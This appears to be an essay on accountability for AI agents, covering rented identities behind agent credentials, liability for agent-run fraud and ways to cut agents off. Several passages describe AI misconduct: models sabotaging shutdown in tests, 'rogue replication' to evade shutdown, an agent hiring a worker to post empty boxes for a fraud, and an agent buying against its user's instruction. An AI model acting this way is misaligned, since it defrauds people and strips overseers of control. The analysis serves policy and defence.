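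One way to reduce those requests is to let people describe what they want in ordinary language and have an AI model turn it into precise permissions. Cryptography can then stop later agents in the chain from expanding those permissions, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that the original choice of permissions may still depend on a model. If the model turns "buy me a photograph" into permission to buy any number of them, every later check will enforce the wrong limit.

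## Does an agent identity scheme survive people who rent out their identity?

Every check in the photograph example would still pass if the café owner had rented her identity to a stranger. A court tracing the 9,000 stolen pictures would get her name, even if she had never heard of the picture library.

Cryptography can prove that an issuer checked a person's identity before giving them a credential, and that whoever sent a request had the matching private key. It can't prove that the credential holder still controls the key or decides what the agent does. Someone who willingly lends her identity can show her face to the camera, sign whatever permission the operator wants and then forget about the agent.

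He and colleagues expect operators to obtain straw principals for China's system by paying people, threatening them or stealing their identities. They assume a black market in verified identities will develop, because every earlier real-name scheme has had one. Their own design checks each person only once, so an operator might need only one person's identity to run a whole swarm of agents.

### Deceived, paid and fabricated holders

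How well a safeguard works depends on who holds the credential. As with mule accounts, the holder may have been deceived or paid, or may not exist at all. Someone acting under threat can pass the same checks as a paid holder. The essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) lists coercion by authoritarian governments among the risks of proof-of-personhood schemes.

Among the safeguards in the table, a liveness check looks for signs that a live person, rather than a photo or video, is in front of the camera; hardware binding keeps the private key in a chip that doesn't release it, so the credential works only on one device.

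| Safeguard | Deceived holder | Paid holder | Fabricated holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential per person | Limits what an operator gets from each victim | Forces the operator to find more lenders | Works if the issuer detects false and duplicate identities |
| Liveness check | She passes | She passes | Stops crude fakes, perhaps not good deepfakes |
| Repeated authentication | Gives her another chance to notice | She passes again, perhaps for a fee | The operator must repeat the deception |
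| Hardware binding | Stops copying, unless the operator has her phone | She hands over the phone | Little help, since the operator owns the phone |
| Spending limit | Limits the harm per identity | Limits the harm per identity | Limits the harm per identity |
| Deposit | A request for money might make her suspicious | The operator can pay it for her | The operator pays and may lose it |
| Reputation lost on misuse | Punishes a victim | Deters her if she needs the credential | The operator loses the time he spent building it |

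Most of these safeguards require the holder to do something, and a paid holder will do it. She can also get around hardware binding by mailing her phone to the operator, or by keeping it at home and letting the operator control it remotely, as the Americans who helped North Korean workers did with laptops.

A deceived holder is easier to help. If the app showed her before each face scan that three agents were selling goods in her name, she might realise something was wrong. A face scan alone gives her no such warning.

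Identity schemes should work best against invented people, because the operator has to get each one past the issuer. Some schemes rely on existing users to vote on or vouch for newcomers. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) warns that deepfakes could pass such tests in bulk. It also notes that when people choose their own time to verify, one person can collect several identities one after another. Making everyone verify at the same time would prevent that, but people paid to lend their identities could still each verify at that time.

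### What 1,000 agents would cost

Suppose an operator wants to run k agents, each person may register m of them, and an identity rents for p. He needs k divided by m identities, rounded up because he can't rent a fraction of a person:

cost = p × (k ÷ m, rounded up)

With k = 1,000, m = 5 and p = $50, he needs 200 identities and pays $10,000. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes 100,000 honest users, of whom 60,000 want one agent each, 30,000 want two to five, 9,000 want six to 20, and 1,000 want 21 to 100.

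| Agents allowed per person | Identities needed for 1,000 agents | Cost at $50 each | Honest users who want more than the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $500 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | $2,500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | $50,000 | 40,000 |

Cutting the limit from 20 to five costs the operator $7,500 more and gets in the way of another 9,000 honest people. A limit of one costs him $50,000, but it would also stop the café owner from using one agent to buy pictures and another to take bookings.

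Renting an identity to run an agent would probably cost more if each person could register fewer agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who, with each issuer giving a person only one. It argues that this limit would make credentials more expensive to buy, because fewer would exist and a seller would be giving up her only one. The same reasoning applies to a limit on agents. Someone who may register five agents but needs only one can rent out the other four registrations. If she could register only one, she would have to give up her own agent to rent out the registration.

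Having several issuers lowers the operator's cost again. Adler and colleagues want more than one issuer so that no single institution controls who can take part online. If a service accepts credentials from three issuers and allows five agents per credential, one lender can cover 15 agents. The operator then needs 67 lenders, and pays $3,350 if each charges $50 for all three credentials.

Bans raise his cost again. If he pays a month's rent in advance and platforms ban each identity after a week, he needs four sets of 200 identities over four weeks, which cost $40,000 in total.

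Whether these sums would deter him depends on how much he earns from each agent. At five agents per identity, each agent costs him $10. The headphone shop took in $3,600 in its first month, so its operator would barely notice that cost. But someone who earns $1 per fake review would need ten reviews from each agent to cover the rent. Limits therefore work best against schemes that need many agents and earn little from each.

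### World IDs for $30

The best-known example of this problem comes from World (formerly Worldcoin), which gives people a World ID after a device called the Orb scans their irises and confirms that they have not signed up before. *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (The Block, May 2023) relayed a Chinese news site's report that people in China, where they could not yet sign up, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30.

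According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*, Worldcoin said buyers were getting verified World IDs rather than iris data. People had been paid to have their eyes scanned, and the resulting IDs went to strangers' apps. The Orb had worked as intended, since each ID came from a real and unique person.

The company reported "a few hundred instances" of the problem when more than 1.7 million people had signed up. If "a few hundred" means 300, that is about one in 5,700 sign-ups. But the company could count only the cases it had found, and a seller who kept quiet would have been hard to spot.

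The $30 price is uncertain too. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that the original report did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. Buyers also wanted the cryptocurrency that Worldcoin planned to give its members, so the price may be a poor guide to what an agent operator would pay. An operator running 1,000 agents, with five per person, would need 200 World IDs. These would cost $6,000 at $30 each, or $23,000 at $115 each, the monthly rent one Facebook seller asked for a courier account.

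Some sellers may not have understood what they were selling. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* mentions allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their IDs and tokens for cash. A person with no other use for a World ID gives up little by selling it, which would help explain a price as low as $30. If people needed the credential for work or banking, they would have more reason to keep it.

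Worldcoin changed its sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that change, presumably so that a buyer could not send the seller a picture of his code. It also said that users could reclaim an ID with a second scan. This makes buying an ID outright risky, because the seller can keep the money and reclaim the ID. The second scan does less to prevent renting, since a lender who is paid $50 every month has a good reason not to reclaim the ID. The company admitted that its precautions did not "entirely safeguard against collusion".

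The trade still draws complaints. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports the online investigator ZachXBT's argument that a black market in verified accounts has undermined Worldcoin's original purpose.

World now openly lets people lend their IDs to agents. It launched a toolkit for this, AgentKit, in March 2026, and calls an agent that carries a delegated World ID a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. An agent running on a rented ID would meet that description, even though the ID's owner would not control the agent.

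Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a trial in which agents bought 500 hats, at most one for each verified person. Limiting purchases per person is better than limiting agents, because honest people can run as many agents as they like and an operator gains nothing from running extra ones. The operator would still gain from renting more people's IDs. A hat is probably not worth a $30 identity, so the trial was an easy test. Concert tickets would be a harder one, and a World Foundation engineer interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* names ticketing as a case where per-person limits are needed.

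### How personhood credentials deal with lending

Adler and colleagues, whose proposal covers many possible designs, treat the lending of credentials as a serious threat. They warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts with their credentials and then hand the accounts to AI agents. Similar services already exist for the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People solve these puzzles on the bots' behalf for a fraction of a cent each.

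Their main remedy is to make credentials expire quickly or to check regularly that the original holder still has them. They concede that preventing transfer is difficult, and that a service may struggle to notice when someone passes an account to an agent after signing up. They suggest that short expiry dates may be easier than repeated checks, which are hard to carry out without weakening the holder's privacy.

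Frequent checks take up everyone's time. Suppose the scheme requires a face scan every week and lenders charge $2 for each one. The operator would pay his 200 lenders another $1,600 over four weeks. If each scan took 30 seconds, 100,000 honest users would spend a total of about 3,300 hours on them in the same period.

Adler and colleagues reply to critics that a scheme can be useful without stopping every misuse. Someone could hand a verified dating profile to an agent and use it for a romance scam, but he would have one profile instead of hundreds. If the site caught him, he could not come back under a new name. That is a good answer for an operator who uses his own credential, but one who rents credentials can come back with somebody else's.

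### Deposits, spending limits and reputation

A deposit gives the operator something to lose. Suppose a scheme requires $100 for each identity and keeps the money if an agent commits fraud. If platforms catch 30% of the operator's 200 identities, he loses $6,000 on top of his $10,000 in rent, and he must put up $20,000 at the start. The people who rent him their identities don't have to risk their own money, because he can pay the deposits for them.

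If the scheme also wrongly kept the deposits of 1% of its 100,000 honest users, 1,000 people would lose a total of $100,000. It would have to deter a lot of operators to justify that. Adler and colleagues similarly object that paid subscriptions are hardest on people with low incomes and too cheap to stop the most profitable abuse. A deposit could, however, compensate victims even if nobody found the operator. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance.

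The same formula applies to a spending or sales limit, with money in place of agents. If a marketplace let each new seller take in only $500 a month, the headphone operator would need eight identities to reach his $3,600. At $50 each, they would cost $400 and leave him with $3,200. The limit would reduce what each lender's account could do, but it would also hold back honest new sellers with good stock.

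Losing a reputation matters only to someone who needs it. Personhood credentials also limit how far the loss can spread because, to protect privacy, they give the holder a different pseudonym at each service. If a marketplace bans a lender's pseudonym, a courier app's operator can't tell that she was banned, so she could rent out the same credential there.

China's registry could cut off all of one person's agents at every service that checks their credentials. Someone renting out their identity would then risk much more, and would probably charge more. But a mistaken block would do just as much damage to an innocent person, including an identity holder who was deceived and had never heard of the agent.

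### Does the lender's name help investigators?

The best argument for binding agents to a person's identity is that it gives investigators a first person to question, while an unregistered agent may leave nobody. A low limit on agents per person also forces an operator to use more lenders. Suppose each lender has an independent 5% chance of providing a useful lead. An operator who spread 1,000 agents over ten lenders would have about a 40% chance of leaving at least one such lead. With a limit of five agents per person, the operator would need 200 lenders and would almost certainly leave one.

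That calculation assumes the lenders' evidence is independent. If all 200 dealt with one broker who used the same false name, they might have only one weak lead between them.

A personhood credential by itself does not help in this way, because it hides the lender's name. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim can sue only a person who can be identified, and that their credential does not provide that identification. A scheme therefore has to give up some privacy if the lender is to serve as a first witness.

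The best argument against binding is that it can make the wrong person look guilty. He et al. describe the step of linking an agent as the point where "accountability is knowingly accepted". A deceived holder has not knowingly accepted accountability, but her record would look the same as an honest owner's, including a face scan and valid signatures. A busy investigator might look no further, especially if the law makes lenders easy to prosecute.

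Binding can also mislead the people who deal with an agent. Chan and colleagues expect them to trust an agent more if it is bound to a legal person, because they could seek compensation from that person if something went wrong. But they would recover little if that person had rented out their identity and had no money. The more services trust verified agents, the more a rented identity is worth to an operator. Chan and colleagues do not list people willingly renting out their identities among the limits of identity binding.

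He and colleagues address this problem, and accept that a conventional investigation may have to take over once a trace reaches the registered person. That seems the right way to use any such scheme. The name is a useful lead, but investigators would need other evidence that the registered person controlled the agent.

### What a field test would have to measure

No published field test seems to show how well an agent identity scheme works when people rent out their identities. The measures He and colleagues plan to publish do not include rented identities.

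A test would first need the price of working access. Advertised prices are a poor guide, since AlgorithmWatch's reporter paid $100 for an account that never arrived. The formula also assumes that the 200th identity costs the same as the first, which may be wrong if willing lenders are scarce. Estimates of the wider market are too imprecise to help. One that Adler and colleagues cite puts the underground trade in registering accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

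Researchers could measure how often a scheme catches lenders by asking volunteers to lend their identities to a test operator, with the platform's permission. The researchers would know which identities were on loan, so they could count how many the checks missed and how long each loan lasted. They could also vary the limits or scanning intervals between groups. But they would learn little about what ordinary people would charge to lend their identities, because the volunteers would not face prison or a real ban.

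Investigators would still need data from real cases. For every 100 traces that reached a named person, they should record how many of those people were running the agent themselves, how many led to the operator, and how many were dead ends. They should also record whether each person who lent an identity was deceived or paid, because a scheme whose traces mostly lead to victims needs different safeguards from one whose traces mostly lead to willing lenders.

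The test should count the honest users who hit the limit, fail a face scan or lose a deposit by mistake, and measure how long it takes to fix these problems. It would also need a comparison, such as randomly assigning some regions a limit of one agent and others a limit of five. Researchers would have to track fraud on services outside the scheme too, since a tighter limit might lead operators to move their agents to services that don't require identification.

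## Who should answer for the harm?

Even if investigators trace the headphone fraud to the woman who rented out her seller account, 40 buyers are still missing $3,600. She did not plan the fraud and may be unable to repay them. Several other people and companies helped make it possible, and a court could hold some of them responsible too.

The example needs one more person to cover everyone who might be responsible for the harm. Suppose buyers start checking the false tracking numbers. To get real ones, the agent hires a man through a task website to post 40 small boxes of packing paper. It tells him they are a delivery test and pays him $5 for each.

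The table gives typical legal grounds in England and the United States, though the details vary.

| Candidate | Likely legal basis | What the candidate must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Account lender | Breach of the marketplace's terms; helping a fraud | Nothing, for the breach; the essential facts, for the crime |
| Operator | Fraud | That the headphones did not exist |
| Hired worker | Helping a fraud | The essential facts, though deliberately not asking may be enough |
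| Marketplace | A promise to refund buyers; consumer law; negligence | Nothing, for a promised refund; for negligence, enough to foresee the harm |
| Reseller | Negligence; helping a fraud | Enough to foresee the harm; the essential facts, for the crime |
| Model provider | Negligence; product liability | Enough to foresee the harm; sometimes nothing, if the product was defective |

### The lender and the operator

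The lender could have prevented the fraud by refusing to share her login, as the marketplace's terms required. If lenders never had to pay for the harm, they could make money from renting out accounts at little risk. But the buyers' losses are 72 times her $50 fee, and she had no control over how large they became. Singapore's offences depend on what a lender knew or should have noticed, which is a reasonable way to decide how much to blame her, but she may still be unable to cover the losses. A fair court might take her $50 and order her to pay more only if she had ignored clear warning signs.

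The operator is the obvious person to charge, if anyone can find him. He knew the headphones did not exist, and it makes no difference that software wrote the listings. His best defence would be that the agent did something he never wanted, such as breaking into buyers' email accounts to delete their complaints.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares the operator to a criminal whose accomplice goes further than planned. Krook says that under English law, the first criminal is responsible for the further crime if he foresaw it as possible. However, the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intent. The operator may therefore have a better defence to a hacking charge than Krook suggests, though he would still be guilty of the fraud.

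### The worker who posted the boxes

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who is unknowingly used by another person to commit a crime. The law treats the person who used them as the perpetrator. Krook's oldest example is Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife was innocent because she didn't know about the poison, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

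If the man with the boxes believed the story about a delivery test, his position is like the wife's and the operator's is like Saunders's. The argument for charging him is that his parcels kept the fraud going and he could have asked why anyone would pay to deliver packing paper. The argument against is that posting a box is legal and he knew only about his own errand. If he suspected a fraud and chose not to ask, Krook thinks his wilful ignorance might count as a guilty state of mind.

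Krook also warns that when an agent's user is hidden, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. Police have long faced the same temptation with money mules. The agent's messages to the worker could be more useful than his conviction, since they might show what the user had told the agent to do.

The doctrine passes responsibility to whoever used the innocent person. Krook argues that when an AI agent does this, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Suppose an honest operator tells his agent to make as much money as it can selling headphones. The agent can't find a supplier, so it takes orders anyway and hires the man to post empty boxes. The operator did not intend fraud, the man did not know about it, and the model's developer did not foresee it. The agent planned everything, but the law does not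 recognise software as a person with a guilty mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that corporate criminal liability does not easily solve this, because it still requires a guilty human whose intent a court can attribute to the company.

Krook measures the gap with five scenarios: an agent that exceeds a lawful instruction, a criminal user, an unknown user, a group of users, and a team of agents. In each, Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker would each be criminally liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the criminal user. Ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no.

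That count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. A crime goes unpunished only if every human involved escapes liability, and in all five scenarios the worker is liable if he knew enough. Krook's count also covers only criminal law. The honest operator might escape prosecution but would probably still owe his buyers a refund. The remaining cases are serious, but in many of them the victim would have someone to sue even if nobody could be punished.

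### Krook's reforms

Krook wants the law to hold users responsible more often. One model is England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. Someone who used an agent known to have criminal tendencies or to lack safeguards would be treated as its "keeper". Krook concedes that this may not help the first time an agent misbehaves, because its user had no reason to think it dangerous. Another proposal is to make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safety measures, though this could also criminalise people who do so for research.

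Krook is less hopeful about requiring a human to approve an agent's decisions. An agent may make hundreds of them, and it is often unclear in advance which ones matter. Sending an email, for example, is routine unless it contains a company's secrets.

Workers might acquire a duty to take reasonable care when an AI agent gives them a task, such as accepting a huge transfer of money, which is Krook's example. But Krook also proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. This could remove much of the protection that innocent agency gives. The man with the boxes might ask sensible questions, receive convincing lies and still be guilty. A duty to ask is fairer because he can comply with it.

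For developers, Krook borrows the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", in which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A company that released an agent with hardly any testing could count as reckless even if no employee intended harm. Krook would add strict liability for harm to society as a whole, as with a chemical that leaks into a river, but this would not cover the loss of forty pairs of headphones.

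Krook rejects punishing the AI agent itself. If a court banned one copy, the user could open another, and a ban on the whole model would affect many copies that had done nothing wrong.

### Resellers and model providers

The reseller in the headphone case is the only company that might be able to connect the agent's model traffic to the operator. If it kept no record of its customer, the best remaining lead is gone. Making it pay when it can't name a customer would give it a reason to keep records. But it may have seen only a small customer asking for help with polite messages about headphones. It had little chance of recognising the fraud, and strict identity checks would burden its honest customers. I would hold it liable for failing to keep basic records rather than for failing to detect the fraud.

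The model provider can spread the cost of harm across millions of customers and is best placed to make the model refuse criminal work. But the operator didn't need to get around any safeguards, because nothing in a polite reply to a buyer shows that the stock doesn't exist. The provider could also point out that it never saw the shop or the complaints about it.

In other cases, an operator does trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer might then argue that the operator's actions broke the chain of causation between its product and the harm. Krook would allow that defence only when the attack was sophisticated, so that companies with weak safeguards could not rely on it. The developer would have to prove who the operator was and that he had bypassed the safeguards. That would be difficult if he had bought access through a reseller that kept no records.

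Developers may also defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted professional practice. Under English law that practice must be logically defensible, so a company couldn't excuse poor testing just by showing that its competitors tested poorly too.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is only weeks old, but it may test what a developer should have foreseen. Even a win for California might have little bearing on the headphone case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, while a provider that sells model access to a stranger through a reseller has much less control.

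### Which human, and which AI?

A court has to know whose agent did what before it can divide responsibility. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that offers to speed up the owner's internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs list an agent that nobody admits to running.

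The "thin identity" described by Arbel and colleagues, which is close to identity binding, would connect an agent's actions to a human principal. The record also has to separate one agent's actions from another's and survive attempts to avoid being traced. Arbel and colleagues point out that even innocent users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since any agent might do something its user has to pay for.

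"Thick identity" means telling one AI agent from another. The 18 copies of the assistant might be one agent or many, depending on whether they pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this matters. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

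They want the law to be able to influence AI agents directly because a human owner can't watch every decision. If a shop worker attacks a customer, making only his employer pay would do little to deter the next attacker. They argue that an AI agent doesn't need feelings for a penalty to work, as long as it pursues goals and the penalty interferes with them.

Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work roughly like this:

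1. A person registers the company and publicly discloses that they own it.
2. An AI manager receives the company's master key. It can give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.
3. Every action carries a digital signature, which a bank or shop can check against a public registry. Anything signed with the company's credentials counts as the company's own act.
4. A victim can sue the company, which can own property and make contracts. If it loses, it has less money for the computing its agents need.

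Arbel and colleagues expect the last step to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to look inside the models. If an AI manager shared its key with agents pursuing other goals, they would soon waste the company's money. Companies that managed their keys badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals.

The connection to a human owner is the more convincing half of the proposal, but the headphone operator could pay someone to own the company for him, just as he paid for the seller account. The owner would also have limited liability, so she would normally lose only what she had invested. Courts can make owners pay more if they underfunded the company or used it to hide a fraud. But if the operator moved each day's takings to a money mule, the company would be nearly empty and the buyers would still have to find him.

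The other half depends on how AI agents respond to the threat of losing money. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties, and invite sceptics to try it. But a model that reacts to a penalty in a simulation may not do so during months of real work. Bankruptcy would also remove a badly run company only after it had harmed someone.

They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a business that profits from suspicious customers may prefer not to check them. They would eventually require agents that do significant business to register and platforms to verify them. A platform that failed to verify an agent might share liability for the harm that agent caused.

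### Should the marketplace pay?

The marketplace hosts the seller's account, collects a fee on each sale, and receives the first complaints. It can also delay payments to sellers. But it didn't lie to anyone, and it checked the lender's identity properly. American platforms often have a further defence in Section 230, a federal law that blocks many claims treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

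The UK already makes banks pay for some frauds committed by others. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. The retired man who sent £6,000 to the student's account would get his money back, minus an excess of up to £100. The student's bank would owe half the refund even if its checks had been perfect, while the second mule's bank would owe nothing.

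The rule doesn't cover customers who take part in the fraud or are grossly negligent, though a bank can't use negligence to refuse a vulnerable customer. Before the rule, the victim's bank usually paid most of any refund, so the bank with the mule's account had less reason to look for mules.

Early figures from the UK's payments regulator showed that victims were getting back well over four-fifths of eligible losses. That is good evidence that the rule compensates people, but it doesn't show whether it prevents fraud. The 69% rise in money muling cases that Cifas reported for early 2026 came after the rule took effect. Besides better labelling, the rise may reflect banks looking harder for mules because they now pay for the ones they miss. A proper evaluation would have to separate such effects from a real change in muling and check whether banks were closing more innocent customers' accounts.

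The same incentive should work fairly well for a marketplace that handles payments. Suppose it charges sellers a 10% fee, so it earned $360 from the headphone shop. If it had to refund half the buyers' losses, it would owe $1,800 and lose $1,440 overall. It would then have good reason to hold a seller's money for a few days after the seller suddenly changes both its stock and its payout account. The mule's bank could owe the other half, since it also hosted an account that the fraud needed.

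Many buyers can already reverse a card payment or claim under a marketplace's guarantee. A new rule would matter most where buyers have no such protection.

Other parts of the UK model would work badly for AI agents. A bank transfer has a known value and a regulated firm at each end, but a fake review or an attempted break-in has no obvious price, and the site that hosts the account may have no money. It would make little sense to charge the volunteers behind the German wiki for what OpenAI's agents posted there. Dishonest buyers could also invent losses, perhaps with a seller's help. And a marketplace that has to pay for the losses every bad seller causes may turn away new sellers, including honest people with no sales history.

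I would start with platforms that take a share of the sale and can delay the seller's payment. The loss in these cases is also easy to measure.

### When the customer agrees but the platform objects

The agent's operator is known in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which tests whether an account holder's consent is enough when the platform has forbidden the agent. The closest precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The court held that Facebook could still withdraw Power's access, and that Power broke the anti-hacking law by continuing after a warning letter.

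The district court took a similar view of Perplexity, finding strong evidence that the company had accessed customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*.

The appeals court disagreed because it saw the customer, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). McCarthy notes that the court also worried Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

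Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The request failed, and the case is back in the district court, still undecided.

Consent therefore matters, but the ruling does not settle who pays when an agent causes harm. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers instead. He also expects courts to examine how much an agent's maker helps its users, because with enough help the maker becomes the one acting, though it is unclear how much is enough.

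The headphone operator would get little help from this ruling. If his own computer logs in with the lender's password, he is the user, and the marketplace never agreed to let him in. The ruling might help the model provider more, because if its servers only send text back to the operator's computer, they have no more contact with the marketplace than Perplexity's servers had with Amazon. That would help the provider against a hacking claim but not necessarily against a negligence claim.

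### Purchases the owner never approved

Sometimes everyone involved is honest and identifiable. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order from her account, the payment company has a record of the charge, and the company that runs the agent has her instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task she gave.

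She may have given the agent general permission to shop weeks earlier. The retailer can see that this permission is still valid, but it can't see today's instruction. Luitel suggests giving each task its own reference number, which would appear in every company's records. Each task would also carry signed limits, like those in the café owner's credential, so the checkout would reject a task marked "no purchase".

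The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require records that connect across all the companies involved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates and goes further, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

Better records would therefore prevent only some of these disputes. Suppose the retailer failed to check the limits, and everyone agrees that the customer said not to buy. She chose to use an agent, the retailer accepted an order it could have refused, and the agent's company supplied software that acted against her instructions. Someone still has to decide who should bear the loss. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but the companies might argue that she authorised the charge when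 she let the agent use her card.

Under the law governing human agents, a person who appoints an agent generally has to accept what the agent does within the authority granted. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI system can't be a legal agent because it can't own property or owe anyone a legal duty. The paper argues that the company providing the service should be the legal agent instead and take full responsibility for what its software does. It also warns that companies often use their terms of service to limit what customers can recover.

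That approach gives a sensible answer in the earlier case of the café owner whose agent downloaded 9,000 extra pictures. The company that ran the agent should pay for them, because it was better able than she was to prevent the downloads. The company might pay less if the library had known about the flaw in its site and not fixed it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the instruction is unclear. If the shirt buyer had written "find me a good shirt and sort it out", the agent could reasonably have taken that to mean it should order one. She should then have to return the shirt or pay for it, like any other customer who changes her mind.

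## How can an agent be stopped when it can change accounts?

The agent can keep selling the missing headphones until somebody stops it. The marketplace can close the shop in seconds, but the operator can rent another login for $50. Closing an account does the most good if it takes away something the operator can't easily replace, or if it happens before he has earned back what he spent on it.

### Where to cut an agent off

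The table compares seven points at which someone could cut off an agent like the one running the headphone shop. The times are rough estimates of how long each step takes once someone has decided to take it. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do usually take much longer.

| Cut-off point | Who can act | How fast | What the operator can use instead | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
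| Session (one login) | Platform or account holder | Seconds | The same password again | Almost nobody |
| Account | Platform | Minutes | Another rented, stolen or invented account | A holder whose login he stole |
| Key | The company that issued it | Seconds to minutes | Another bought or exposed key | The key's owner |
| Linked group of accounts | Platform | Hours or days, mostly for tracing | New accounts with fresh details | People who share an address or device with a suspect |
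| Payment method | Bank, card company or marketplace | Minutes | Another money mule | A mule who can't reach her own wages |
| Hosting | Cloud company | Minutes, once it knows which machine | Another host or a home computer | Customers who share the server |
| Model access | Model provider or reseller | Minutes | Another reseller or another model | The reseller's other customers |

Ending a session achieves little if the agent still has the password. For a seller account, the marketplace would also have to change the password and remove the operator's phone from the recovery settings. Similarly, South warns that revoking an agent's credential ends its current access, but its identity may stay registered and trusted until somebody removes it completely.

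Helper agents can survive when someone cuts off the agent that created them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which revoking one credential cancels every credential derived from it, including those of helpers. It also cites NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. These tools help companies control their own agents, but the headphone operator has no reason to use either.

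Cutting off model access can stop an agent on every platform at once, but it can also affect many more people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an extreme case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access didn't return until July 1. A provider that can identify the operator's key can avoid cutting off other users. If it can identify only the reseller, it must either cut off all the reseller's customers or wait for the reseller to find the right one.

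Some AI models also resist being switched off in tests. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial. In a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common problems, at roughly 16%. A marketplace doesn't need the model's cooperation, because closing the account blocks the program that logs in and clicks, although that program may have another login to try.

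Cutting off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Perez points out that sent messages and completed payments remain, and that instructions already on their way may still take effect. If the agent has scheduled 50 listings with a separate publishing tool, cutting off the model won't stop them from appearing.

### When the operator runs the model himself

The last row of the table no longer applies if the operator runs a copy of an openly available model on his own computer. No provider can then refuse his requests, the developer can't recall the model, and he doesn't need a hosting company. He might have to accept a weaker model, but he doesn't need the best one to write polite messages about headphones.

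In theory, somebody could still stop his hardware. Perez discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. No law Perez surveyed covers the chips, servers or power supply behind a running agent, and export controls govern who can buy chips rather than what people do with them. The manufacturer or regulator would also have to decide which private computers may keep working, which is a lot of power to give them to stop a fraudulent shop.

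The operator still needs a marketplace, buyers and a way to receive money, so platforms and banks become more important as models become easier to run at home. Platforms and banks may have much less to cut off if an agent only posts messages and can open its own accounts.

An agent might also spread without its operator's help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The paper recommends that organisations limit how much their agents can spend and how many copies can run. An honest company can set those limits in advance, but nobody can impose them on an operator who runs everything himself.

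### How soon does a ban have to come?

Suppose a replacement account costs c and earns its operator v a day after running costs. If the platform closes it on day t, the operator's profit is:

profit = v × t − c

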